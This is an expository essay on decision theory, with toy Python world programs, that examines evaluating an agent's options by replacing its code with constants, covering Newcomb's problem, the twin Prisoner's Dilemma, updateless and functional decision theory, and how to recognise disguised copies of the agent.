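# Replacing an agent's code in a world program to define what its actions would bring about

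## World programs that contain the agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions, given what it believes and wants. In nearly every version, the agent should compare what would happen if it took each action, and much of the disagreement in the field is about what "would happen" means. In 2009 and 2010, several contributors to the discussion site LessWrong studied that question using computer programs as agents instead of people. They wrote the whole decision situation as a program that contained the agent, and asked what it could mean for the agent to act differently.

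Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) gave a very simple version of the set-up, with two Python functions. The function `agent()` returns a whole number that stands for an action. The function `world()` runs `agent()` and returns a utility, a number that is higher the better things turn out for the agent. Nothing is random, and `agent()` has access to the source code of both functions. The goal is to write `agent()` so that `world()` returns as high a number as possible, across many worlds that the programmer has not seen in advance. A *world program* is a program that, like `world()`, describes a decision situation, contains the agent and returns the utility of the outcome. An *agent program* is a program that, like `agent()`, outputs the agent's action.

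Neither of them takes any input. Vladimir Nesov made much of this a few weeks later, in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). A *constant program* has no parameters, so its code alone fixes its output. It is tempting to treat the places where `world()` runs `agent()` as a slot into which the agent drops its choice. But anyone can paste the full text of `agent()` into each of those places, Nesov points out, and then `world()` is one block of code with no slot in it anywhere. (Some agents do receive observations. Their agent program can return a *policy*, a mapping from every input the agent might receive to an action, and it is then a constant program again.)

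Most theories of choice start with an agent outside its world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the difference in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can compare presses by comparing the function's outputs. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, and her action is one more fact about that world, so she has no function to try inputs on.

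Suppose that `agent()` returns 1, and we ask what `world()` would have returned if `agent()` had returned 2. Running the code of `agent()` gives 1 as surely as adding 6,288 to 1,048 gives 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make this comparison in *Functional Decision Theory* and conclude that no possible world exists in which a decision function has a different output on the same input. The question therefore supposes a contradiction, whereas "what if somebody had caught the glass?" supposes something that could have happened but didn't.

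Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and classical logic and probability theory both handle them badly. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so "if `agent()` returned 2, `world()` would return 1,000" is true, and so is the same sentence with a billion in place of 1,000. In probability theory, an agent that is certain of returning 1 assigns probability zero to returning 2, and conditioning on an event of probability zero requires dividing by zero. Yet some counterpossibles seem more sensible than others. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of P = NP, the conjecture (which most experts disbelieve) that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If it held, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail, and this seems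 reasonable to believe even for someone with a proof that P and NP differ. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that would serve decision theory. Replacing the agent's code is a candidate for the narrow case that decision theory needs, where the impossible supposition is about the agent's own output.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma

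The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque one holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already been and gone, and she put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the 1,000 behind. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use she is right 99% of the time. In Slepnev's program the prediction cannot fail, because it consists of running the agent. With 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, a program equivalent to his is:

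```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

Both calls to `agent()` run the same deterministic code, so `prediction` and `choice` always match. The program can return 1,000,000 or 1,000, but not 1,001,000 (both boxes taken, both full) or 0 (the opaque box taken alone, and empty).

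The Prisoner's Dilemma has two players, each of whom cooperates or defects without hearing from the other. In Soares and Fallenstein's version each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. What makes it a *twin* Prisoner's Dilemma is that the opponent is an identical program, and that each player knows it:

```
PAYOFF = {("C","C"): 2, ("D","D"): 1, ("D","C"): 3, ("C","D"): 0}

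def world():
    mine = agent()
    twin = agent()
    return PAYOFF[mine, twin]
```

Again half of the outcomes are out of reach. Only the entries for 2 and 1 can ever come up.

Philosophers have argued for decades over what a rational agent does here. Many hold that it defects against its twin and takes both boxes, and that Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays for a predicted action, however the agent arrives at it, and that any agent is free to be one that predictably takes one box. The dispute matters for replacing code because the two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when the agent's action varies.

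### A program's text and what it computes

Two programs can be identical in their text or in the function they compute. A program's *text* is its string of characters, and its *function* is the pairing of each input with an output. For example, `return 2` and `return 1 + 1` are different texts that compute the same function. A constant program has no inputs, so its function is a single value.

In a comment on Slepnev's post, one reader suggested working with the function a world program computes rather than the program's text, since many texts compute the same function and the choice among them looks arbitrary. Another commenter disagreed, saying that a world program defines one constant and that what matters is how the program defines it. This reply seems right. The function that Newcomb's `world()` computes is just a number, 1,000,000 for a one-boxing agent, and a number contains no agent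 or decision. The connection between the agent's output and the outcome is in the text, but the text can hide it. Nesov's essay has a variant of the Newcomb program in which the prediction comes from `agent2()`, a program that returns the same output as `agent()` but may be written differently.

A world program can run the agent's code, as both programs above do, or hold it as data for another program to search, compare or simulate. An example in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) does both. In one branch, the world program calls the agent, `S`, on the input "heads". In another, it passes `S` to a routine named `Omega_Predict`, whose inner workings Dai leaves open, and acts on the prediction. The agent's choice determines what the call returns. Whether it also determines the prediction depends on how accurate `Omega_Predict` is, and the agent has to examine how the routine works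 to find that out.

A program *halts* if it finishes after a finite number of steps. Otherwise, it runs forever. An agent inside its own world program may fail to halt. If `agent()` runs `world()` to find out what `world()` returns, then `world()` runs `agent()`, which runs `world()` again, and neither ever returns anything. Replacing the call to `agent()` in `world()` with a constant breaks this particular loop, because a constant does not call anything.

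All this assumes that a program can have access to its own source code. Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, guarantees that for any program that operates on a text, there is another that does the same thing to its own text. The program can do this without containing a complete copy of itself, using a technique called quining. It stores a template of its code with a gap in it, then fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template to produce the whole text.

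### What varies: an action or an algorithm's output

Causal decision theory, the standard theory in academic philosophy, defines exactly what would happen if the agent did a. The usual formal version comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It represents the situation as a graph with a node for each variable, including the agent's action, and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate the action a, one cuts the arrows leading into the action node, sets that node to a, and recomputes only the variables downstream of it.

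In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player's action causes the other's, so the surgery leaves the twin with some fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperation is worth 2p and defection is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defection looks better by 1 whatever p is. In Newcomb's problem, the same surgery doesn't change the contents of the opaque box, so two-boxing looks better by 1,000. Both calculations give weight to outcomes that the two world programs cannot return, such as the lone defector's payoff of 3.

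Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed varying the output of the decision algorithm instead. Dai considers what would follow if `S` returned the string Y on a given input rather than the string Z. The most immediate consequence is that every program that calls `S` on that input receives Y. He treats the physical universe as another program that runs `S`, so the agent's choice has its effect at every such call. Yudkowsky's version, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), keeps Pearl's graphs and adds nodes for the results of computations.

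Yudkowsky's reason for adding nodes for the results of computations to causal graphs does not depend on any theory of choice. Suppose two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are both set to multiply 123 by 456, and an observer knows the exact starting state of each. Under the ordinary rules for causal graphs, any remaining uncertainty about the two displays should be independent, because the observer already knows everything upstream of them. But anyone who learns that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088 will expect the same number on Venus. Yudkowsky argues that the graph is missing a common parent, which is the unknown result of the multiplication. An agent and an accurate prediction of that agent are related in the same way as the two calculators.

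Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote the two theories as nearly the same formula. Leaving out observations, causal decision theory picks the action a that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT} = a))$$

where V is utility and "do" stands for Pearl's surgery. Functional decision theory, their own proposal, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G) = a))$$

where FDT(P, G) is a node for what the decision procedure outputs, given the agent's beliefs P and its graph G. In Newcomb's problem the action and the prediction both hang from that node. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, setting it to one-boxing gives an expected 990,000 dollars and setting it to two-boxing gives 11,000.

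Anna Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, described an intermediate position in which agents set a node for their own "innards". These agents one-box because the predictor scans the agent's brain, so the prediction depends on what is in it. But setting that node would presumably not change the action of a twin with separate innards. Credit for the idea of setting the algorithm's output is slightly unsettled. Soares and Fallenstein named Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), but in 2015 they credited Dai and Yudkowsky, working independently.

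The weakness of the graphical version is that someone has to draw the arrows from a computation to everything that depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a method for finding these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Six years later, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly concluded that functional decision theory would need something like a formal theory of logical causality. A world program seems to avoid this problem. It already specifies exactly how the outcome follows from everything in it, including the agent, so perhaps one could edit the program and run it without drawing a graph.

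One way to evaluate an action is to find the agent's code in the world program, replace it with a constant that returns that action, run the result, and compare the utilities that different constants give. A reader of Slepnev's post described this procedure and asked what Slepnev's own method, a search for proofs, added to it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar method and find that it saves no work. Their variant agent asks what would happen if it decided by a different function, and tries out functions from a list. But Newcomb's predictor predicts the function that the agent really uses, so the agent must imagine her predicting as though that function behaved like the substitute. Working out what else in the world would change along with it is the original problem again. In a world program, this becomes the more concrete question of which stretches of code to replace.

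## Replacing calls to the agent with a constant

The simplest version of the procedure finds the agent by its name. A *call site* is a place in the world program where the agent program runs by name, such as the two places in the Newcomb program that read `agent()`. The procedure writes each available action in turn at every call site, and returns the one whose edited program gives the highest utility. An agent with access to the text of its world program could do this itself:

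```
def agent():
    best_action, best_utility = None, None
    for action in ACTIONS:
        edited = WORLD_TEXT.replace("agent()", repr(action))
        utility = run(edited)
        if best_utility is None or utility > best_utility:
            best_action, best_utility = action, utility
    return best_action
```

Here `WORLD_TEXT` is the text of `world()`, `repr` writes an action out as code, and `run` executes the edited text and returns its result. That result is the *replacement counterfactual* for the action. In Newcomb's problem, trying action 2 (two-boxing) produces this program:

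```
def world():
    prediction = 2
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = 2
    return opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

Replacing both calls to the agent with 2 makes the prediction 2, so the opaque box is empty and the program returns 1,000. Replacing them with 1 puts the million in the opaque box, and the program returns 1,000,000. The procedure therefore takes one box.

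In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, replacing both calls to the agent with C gives a payoff of 2 and replacing both with D gives 1, so the procedure cooperates. Causal decision theory defects because it in effect replaces only the call for the agent's own move and leaves the twin's move at some fixed value.

As Nesov notes in *Controlling Constant Programs*, a control problem usually comes with an explicit function from control variables to an outcome. Solving it means finding the best values for those variables. A constant program has no variables to set, but replacing every call to the agent with a constant a supplies one. If W(a) is the utility that the resulting world program returns, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary maximization of W, with W(1) = 1,000,000 and W(2) = 1,000.

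### When the computed values are right

The procedure has three requirements. First, the world must call the agent by name wherever it runs the agent, so that a search for the name finds every call. Second, the edited program must halt for every action. A world containing the line `while agent() == 2: pass` loops forever once 2 replaces the call, so the procedure never compares anything. Third, the world must depend on the agent only through the value that `agent()` returns. This excludes a world that measures how long `agent()` takes, because a constant takes no time to compute. It also excludes an agent that changes a variable the world reads later, and a predictor that receives the agent's code as an argument.

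Strictly speaking, no physical computer meets the last condition. Every computer gives off heat and exerts a tiny gravitational pull, and both depend on how its transistors reach an answer as well as on the answer itself. These effects are presumably too small to matter for most problems.

Suppose that the conditions hold and that `agent()` in fact returns the action A. Then W(A) is exactly what the unedited `world()` returns. To see this, run the original and the edited program side by side:

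1. The two programs carry out the same steps until they reach the first call site.
2. There, the original runs `agent()`, which returns A and changes nothing else. The edited program already has A written in that place.
3. Both continue with the same value and the same memory, so they match until the next call site, where step 2 applies again.
4. The edited program halts, so there are only finitely many calls to get through, and both programs return the same utility.

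An agent running this procedure therefore does as well as any agent could. It returns the action with the highest W, so `world()` returns the highest value of W. Any other agent program under the same name would return some action b, making `world()` return W(b), which cannot be higher.

The argument covers only the action that the agent takes. For any other action b, there is no run of the original program to check W(b) against. W(b) is still well defined as what `world()` would return if the programmer had installed an agent that always returns b. Running this edited program avoids the contradiction in supposing that the existing `agent()` returns b, but it does not settle whether the edited program is the right guide to what the existing agent's other options are worth.

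The correctness argument doesn't show that the procedure replaced every call to the agent, because missing a call can only change the values of actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose the agent one-boxes and the procedure replaces only the second call in the Newcomb program. Replacing it with 1 (one-boxing) gives 1,000,000, which is correct. Replacing it with 2 (two-boxing) gives 1,001,000, which the original program cannot return for any agent.

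Running an edited program avoids a mistake that agents can make when they reason about themselves. In a puzzle from the computer scientist Gary Drescher, action number 6 is worth 6, action number 7 is worth 7, and so on. An agent that knows it always picks the best action might suppose that it picks number 6, and infer that number 6 must be worth at least as much as number 7. Dai answered that his agent would simulate the program with "return 6" in place of its own code and get a value of 6. The edited code returns 6 regardless of what the actions are worth, so nothing in the program implies that 6 was the best choice.

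### One output or a whole policy

Agents that receive inputs need a more careful rule. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the input X contains all of the agent's memories and observations. The agent finds every call to `S` on X in the world program and chooses the output that leads to the best run of the program. Dai's theory later became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT), because the agent doesn't use X to revise its probabilities for different world programs. The agent can ignore any program that never calls `S` on X and doesn't otherwise depend on the answer, since no choice of output changes how that program runs.

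Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with 100 dollars. In a simplified version of Dai's program, where Omega predicts by calling `S("heads")`, both branches call the agent on the same input, so the same constant replaces both calls. Paying leaves the agent with 0 dollars on heads and 10,100 on tails, an average of 5,050, while refusing leaves it with 100 either way. So the agent pays, even though the coin has already landed heads and paying earns it nothing in that branch.

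Replacing the output on a single input is enough there. In February 2010 Dai found a problem where it isn't. Omega copies the agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy chooses A or B, and they cannot communicate. If they choose differently, each gets 10 dollars, and otherwise they get nothing. Counting the total as the utility, the world program is:

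```
def world():
    first = S(1)
    second = S(2)
    return 20 if first != second else 0
```

Copy 1 can replace `S(1)` with A or B, but it must also decide how to handle `S(2)`. If it leaves that call alone, the edited program runs `S` on the input 2. `S` then follows the same procedure as copy 2 and runs a program that contains `S(1)`, so the recursion never ends. Copy 1 therefore needs some assumption about how the other output relates to its own.

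Dai considered two assumptions about how the copies' choices are related. If the copies always choose the same option, A and B both earn nothing. If they always choose differently, A and B look equally good, so copy 1 might as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they earn nothing.

His repair was to have the agent set its input aside at first and compare whole policies. He called the new version UDT1.1, and the original became UDT1. There are four policies here:

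| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies still tie for best, but the tie is harmless because both copies run the same code, including whatever rule breaks ties, and so choose the same policy. If they choose the one in the third row, each copy looks up its own number, and copy 1 returns A while copy 2 returns B. The endless loop is also gone, because the agent replaces `S` with a complete lookup table, leaving no calls to `S` in the edited program.

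The two versions differ by one argument in the formulas that McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives for them. Let E stand for a possible execution history, meaning a complete record of how the world programs run, and let U(E) be its utility. On input X, UDT1 returns the output Y that maximizes

$$\sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

whereas UDT1.1 finds the mapping f from inputs to outputs that maximizes

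$$\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

and returns f(X). M is what Dai called the agent's "mathematical intuition". It gives the probability of each history if the agent were to return Y on input X, or to follow f. Dai offered it as a placeholder and didn't go into how it works. Replacing code is one way to fill the placeholder in UDT1.1: put f in place of `S` everywhere, run the result, and give probability 1 to the history that occurs. For UDT1 there is no equally complete recipe, since putting Y at the calls on X leaves open what happens at the calls on other inputs.

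This leaves room to defend UDT1 by choosing M so that copy 1 expects copy 2 to return B, and copy 2 expects copy 1 to return A. Each copy then has a clear best output, and together they win. However, somebody has to supply these expectations, which already contain the solution.

Expectations can also be correct and still lead to a poor result. Suppose the two copies each press one of two buttons. Both win 100 dollars if both press the first button, both win 200 if both press the second, and they win nothing if they press different ones. If each expects the other to press the first, pressing the first is worth 100 dollars and pressing the second is worth nothing. So both press the first, and each expectation is correct. If the agent compares whole policies instead, both copies press the second button and win 200 dollars.

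Comparing policies takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With two possible outputs, there are 4 policies for 2 inputs but 1,048,576 for 20 inputs. McAllister points out that the search needs to be done only once, since it doesn't depend on which input arrives.

Sometimes the agent can avoid the search. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds 5 red and 5 white balls. The world program draws them one at a time, and before each draw it calls `S` on the list of colors drawn so far. `S` returns a probability that the next ball is red, and the program scores each prediction separately, by the logarithm of the probability given to the color that comes up. The best prediction is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, such as 4/9 after one red ball, whatever `S` returns on other lists. The agent can therefore choose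 each output separately. It needs to compare policies only when the value of its output on one input depends on its output on another, as with Omega's two copies.

### Who marks the call sites

In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a reader asked what searching for proofs offered beyond this procedure when the world depends on the agent only through call sites that are easy to identify. "Admittedly, not much," Slepnev replied. He had already guessed that most proofs about what an action leads to would need only the call sites in `world()`, and not the code of `agent()`. For such worlds, the two methods therefore use much the same information.

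He gave one exception, a world that calls `agent2()`, which provably returns the same value as `agent()`. A search for proofs would find this connection, which a search for the name would miss. In any case, Slepnev wrote, he had meant to show that an agent with perfect self-knowledge can still consider what it could have done instead. The reader had been hoping for applications to game theory, where the rest of the world often does depend on the agent's source code.

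Slepnev's concession covers only worlds where the call sites are easy to identify, and they are easy to identify because whoever wrote the program used the same name in each place. One participant in the discussions of Dai's theory thought that this begged the question. Writing `agent()` for both the prediction and the choice already settles that the prediction depends on the decision, which is the very thing that causal decision theorists deny. They could write the problem differently. Suppose that they paste the agent's code into the program a second time under the name `agent_copy()`, and change one line of the Newcomb program to `prediction = agent_copy()`. The procedure now finds a single call site, at the choice. Whatever `agent_copy()` returns, two-boxing comes out 1,000 ahead. (An agent that ran the procedure itself wouldn't get even this far, because its copy would run the same procedure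 on the same world forever.)

One reply was that the world program is part of the problem description, which comes before any analysis. On this view, if two programs fit a description but return different utilities for some action, the description was incomplete. The critic answered that the description was complete as far as the physical facts go. Both programs have the same boxes and the same predictor, and both return the same amount for what the agent actually does. They differ only in what would happen if the agent did something else, which a decision theory is supposed to determine. The critic accepted that Dai's way of writing such programs was correct, but wanted a principle that explained why.

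This objection to the call-site procedure seems right, since the procedure takes the marks as given and cannot check them. However, Dai's 2009 essay suggests a principle by distinguishing the *computational* consequences of a choice from its *logical* consequences. Computational consequences run through programs that call `S`. Logical consequences also run through programs that call some other subroutine with the same output as `S` on every input. If logical consequences count, `agent_copy()` depends on the decision just as much as `agent()` does, and the two ways of writing Newcomb's problem should get the same answer. But applying this standard means replacing code based on what it computes, which cannot be determined from the name at a call site.

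## Copies of the agent written in different code

A program can compute the agent's decision without calling `agent()` by name. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* has a version of Newcomb's problem, `world2()`, in which a separate program makes the prediction:

```
def world2():
    prediction = agent2()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
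```

As noted earlier, `agent2()` returns the same action as `agent()` but may be written differently. A procedure that searches for the name `agent()` replaces the choice and leaves the prediction alone. This is *under-substitution*, which means leaving in place some part of the world that computes the agent's decision. The edited programs return these amounts:

| `agent2()` returns | `agent()` replaced with 1 (one-boxing) | `agent()` replaced with 2 (two-boxing) |
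|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

Two-boxing yields 1,000 more than one-boxing whatever `agent2()` returns, so the agent takes both boxes. `agent2()` matches the agent, so it also returns 2, and `world2()` returns 1,000. A one-boxing agent with a matching predictor would get 1,000,000.

The agent can't discover this mistake from its payoff. Since `agent2()` returns 2, the agent calculates 0 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing. It then takes both boxes and receives the 1,000 it expected.

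If a programmer deleted `agent()`, installed a program that always returns 1, and left the text of `agent2()` alone, `world2()` would return 0. But `agent2()` would then no longer match the agent, and in Nesov's problem it must. So 0 is the right answer to a different problem, in which the predictor is wrong.

An explicit description of how the world uses the agent's action can make the error more tempting. Nesov's `world3(action)` has the same code as `world2()`, except that it uses the parameter `action` where `world2()` calls `agent()`. The agent's output is passed in as that parameter, so the problem is the same, but `action` now looks like a control variable, and varying it gives the same misleading table. Nesov calls this "explicit dependence bias". His remedy is to put the agent back into the program, so that the world is again a constant program, and to work out from scratch what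 depends on the decision. When a commenter proposed replacing the agent's call with each action and running the result, Nesov referred him to `world2()`.

### Simulating without correlating

Causal decision theory (CDT) also values two-boxing at 1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the prediction is. A 2012 LessWrong post, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, explains the resemblance. (ADT is ambient decision theory, Nesov's relative of UDT.) The post divides an agent's reasoning between a *simulator* and a *correlator*. The simulator runs a constant program for up to L steps to try to find out what it returns. The correlator compares the source code of two programs and looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that they return the same thing. On this account, a causal decision theorist is an agent with a simulator and no correlator.

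In the discussion below the post, its author explained how such an agent would choose. The agent evaluates the world program, spending at most L steps on each function. If a function takes longer, the agent treats its output as an unknown and continues. The result is a formula with several unknowns, including the agent's own action. The agent assigns probabilities to the other unknowns and picks the best action. For `world2()`, the formula is 1,000,000 if the prediction is 1, plus 1,000 if the agent two-boxes, so two-boxing is better whatever probabilities the agent assigns.

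More computing power doesn't let the agent learn the prediction by running `agent2()` to the end if `agent2()` is itself a copy of the agent under another name and both run the replacement procedure. As with `agent_copy()` earlier, each run of the edited program calls the copy, which starts another run of the same program, so the agent never acts. A limit of L steps on each run stops the regress, but `agent2()` has the same limit and must spend L steps on a run of its own before it can finish. It therefore needs more than L steps in total, and the run that `agent()` started always reaches its limit before `agent2()` finishes, however large L is. The agent doesn't learn the prediction and takes both boxes.

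A commenter asked what the simulator-only agent would do if a world program called the same function twice, as in the version of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma given earlier. The author replied that the agent would directly control both calls, so it would cooperate even without a correlator. To represent the dilemma as causal decision theorists understand it, the world program must make the twin a separate function with the same source code but a different name. On this account, causal and updateless agents differ only over copies that don't have the agent's own name.

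### Five tests for a copy

An agent with a correlator needs a criterion for when other code counts as a copy. A very simple agent can illustrate the options. It receives an offer in two parts, `x` dollars and `y` dollars, both whole numbers that are zero or more. It returns 1 to accept and 2 to refuse:

```
def S(x, y):
    total = x + y
    return 1 if total > 10 else 2
```

The strictest test is *identical text*, apart from the name of the function. It finds a pasted copy called `S_copy`, which a search for the name `S` misses. But the test fails if someone changes `total` to `t` in the copy. A more generous test allows for *renamed variables*. It renames the variables in each program to `v1`, `v2` and so on, in order of appearance, and then compares the texts. This still misses a program that does the same arithmetic in fewer lines:

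```
def S_short(x, y):
    return 1 if x + y > 5 + 5 else 2
```

To find this one, the agent can rewrite each program into a *normal form*. It applies a fixed list of simplifying rules, none of which changes what a program returns, until no rule applies any more. One rule might replace a variable with its definition, and another might add up constants. Both `S` and `S_short` then become `return 1 if x + y > 10 else 2`, with the same text. However, these two rules do nothing for a program that moves `y` over to `x` one dollar at a time:

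```
def S_loop(x, y):
    while y > 0:
        x, y = x + 1, y - 1
    return 1 if x > 10 else 2
```

The number of times this loop runs depends on the input, so no fixed number of simplifications removes it. Two programs are *provably equivalent* if a stated formal theory proves that they give the same output on every input. The theory could be Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for whole numbers. A proof by induction on `y` shows that the loop always ends with the sum of the two original numbers in `x`, so `S_loop` counts as a copy under this definition.

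The 2012 post raised the possibility that an agent could do without a theorem prover and find every correlation by running programs and comparing source code. A commenter objected that this would fail for `f()+g()` and `g()+f()` if `f` and `g` take too long to run. The texts differ and the agent can't evaluate either sum, but anyone who knows that the order of addition doesn't matter can see that they are equal. The author replied by deriving that law from comparisons between recursive definitions of addition, but conceded that using it meant working with code that appears nowhere in the world program. I think most logicians would agree that an agent that invents new code to compare it is already proving theorems.

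The most generous test is *extensional equivalence*, which requires only that two programs in fact give the same output on every input. The following program passes it but is not provably equivalent to `S` in PA:

```
def S_guarded(x, y):
    if proves_contradiction(x):
        return 2 if x + y > 10 else 1
    return 1 if x + y > 10 else 2
```

The function `proves_contradiction(x)` decodes the number `x` as text and checks whether that text is a valid proof in PA that 0 = 1. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the function always halts. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, no number encodes such a proof, so `S_guarded` never runs the reversed rule under its `if` and always agrees with `S`. But if PA could prove that the two programs always agree, it could also prove its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 it cannot do unless it is inconsistent. Stronger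 theories, such as standard set theory, can prove that the programs agree, so whether two programs are provably equivalent depends on the theory.

This gap between proof and truth exists only for programs that take inputs or fail to halt. PA can verify any finite run, so it can prove that two constant programs match whenever both halt with the same output. If `agent2()` returns what `agent()` returns, PA can therefore prove it.

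Unfortunately, a proof that works by running `agent()` is useless to the agent, which would have to finish deciding before it could use the proof to decide. It would also prove too much, since it would match `agent()` with any unrelated program that happens to return the same number. The agent needs a proof that the two outputs are equal which doesn't go through what either output is. Such a proof might show that `agent2()` is a rewritten version of `agent()`. (Slepnev's agent, which searches for proofs about the outcome, can use such a connection without first drawing up a list of copies.)

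### Partial and noisy copies

Some programs depend on the agent's decision without computing all of it. Dai gave two examples in *Towards a New Decision Theory*: a subroutine `S'` that returns only the first bit of `S`'s output, and one that matches `S`'s output on only some inputs.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem returns two bits. The first encodes which boxes it takes, and the second encodes whether it uses its left or right hand. A predictor that computes only the first bit is always right about the boxes, but it fails every test for a copy because its output is one bit long and the agent's is two. When the procedure tries the output 01, it should replace the predictor with 0, not with 01. This requires a rule for deriving the predictor's output from the agent's, which a list of exact copies doesn't contain. If `S'` matches `S` on only some inputs, the procedure must also identify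 those inputs so that it can substitute the new policy there and leave the rest of `S'` unchanged.

Soares and Fallenstein consider a noisy copy. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If p is the probability of a match, the payoffs given earlier make cooperation worth 2p, and defection worth

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 3 = 3 - 2p$$

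At 80%, cooperation is worth 1.6 and defection 1.4. The two are equal at 75%, and below that it is better to defect.

Replacement correctly handles an opponent that is a noisy copy of the agent if the world program writes the opponent as a call to `agent()` followed by a random draw that sometimes reverses the answer. The procedure replaces the call and averages over the draws. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that an algorithm may correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and that other agents may act on an imperfect model of how the agent behaves. In their example, an artificial agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, the agent's expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. The programmers know a lot about the agent's code,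 but it seems unlikely that their thinking contains even a noisy copy of it.

Other predictors have no model of the agent. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. No part of this predictor computes the agent's decision, so leaving the predictor's code unchanged is not under-substitution. The prediction is the same in every edited program, and two-boxing comes out 1,000 ahead. MacAskill expects functional decision theory to recommend two-boxing too, and he counts this against the theory. In his view, most ways of predicting people are like this, and the intuition in favor of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

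He mentions Abram Demski's reply, which is to accept two-boxing in these cases. I find this convincing for a predictor who looks only at nationality. A Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 and a Scot who takes one gets $1,000,000, because the choice doesn't change their nationality. If the predictor instead runs a copy of the agent, nobody gets $1,001,000.

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. If a simple physical process gradually became more like a predictor, functional decision theory would eventually switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. The noisy Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that the effect of such a change depends on how the theory treats imperfect copies. With a graded dependence, the recommendation switches at 75%, where both actions are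 worth 1.5, so switching doesn't change the expected payoff. With an all-or-nothing test for copies, the agent values cooperation at 2 and defection at 1 while the opponent passes, but once a small change makes the opponent fail, defection looks better by 1. MacAskill's objection seems right about tests of that kind.

### Worlds with no subprogram to replace

All of these tests compare the agent with another piece of code, which someone must first identify. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether an agent would still recognize its opponent if the opponent's code were written in a different programming language or obfuscated (deliberately made hard to read).

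A LessWrong contributor suggested a more extreme version, in which someone renames every symbol in the agent's code, scrambles the code, and runs it in an interpreter on an emulated computer. That computer runs inside a browser on another emulated computer, all within a world program that also contains a planet and several billion people.

The interpreter's code is the same whatever program it runs, so replacing it with a constant would also break everything else that runs on it. The agent's code is somewhere in the data that the interpreter reads. If the scrambling includes encryption, the original text contains no readable version of the agent to cut out. A readable version exists only once the program is running, and perhaps only a few instructions at a time.

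This example was a reply to a proposal to rule out hidden copies by definition. Under the proposal, a world program receives the agent's policy as an argument and may not refer to the agent's choices in any other way. The proposal's defender argued that nobody could then hide a copy in the world, because the world's author has to finish writing the program before the agent settles on a policy. The critic replied that copying an agent requires only its code, which exists before the agent has chosen anything. The proposal does make textbook problems easier to state, and it exposes problems that leave something out. But it requires the world's author to find every copy, and the critic noted that nobody has done this for the actual world.

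Conway's Game of Life doesn't even have an interpreter. The mathematician John Horton Conway devised it in 1970, and it takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. According to Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life*, these rules are enough to simulate any Turing machine, so they can carry out any computation. Enthusiasts have built clocks, wires and logic gates out of live cells. In *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century of the Game of Life*, Stephen Wolfram describes following this effort for about half a century.

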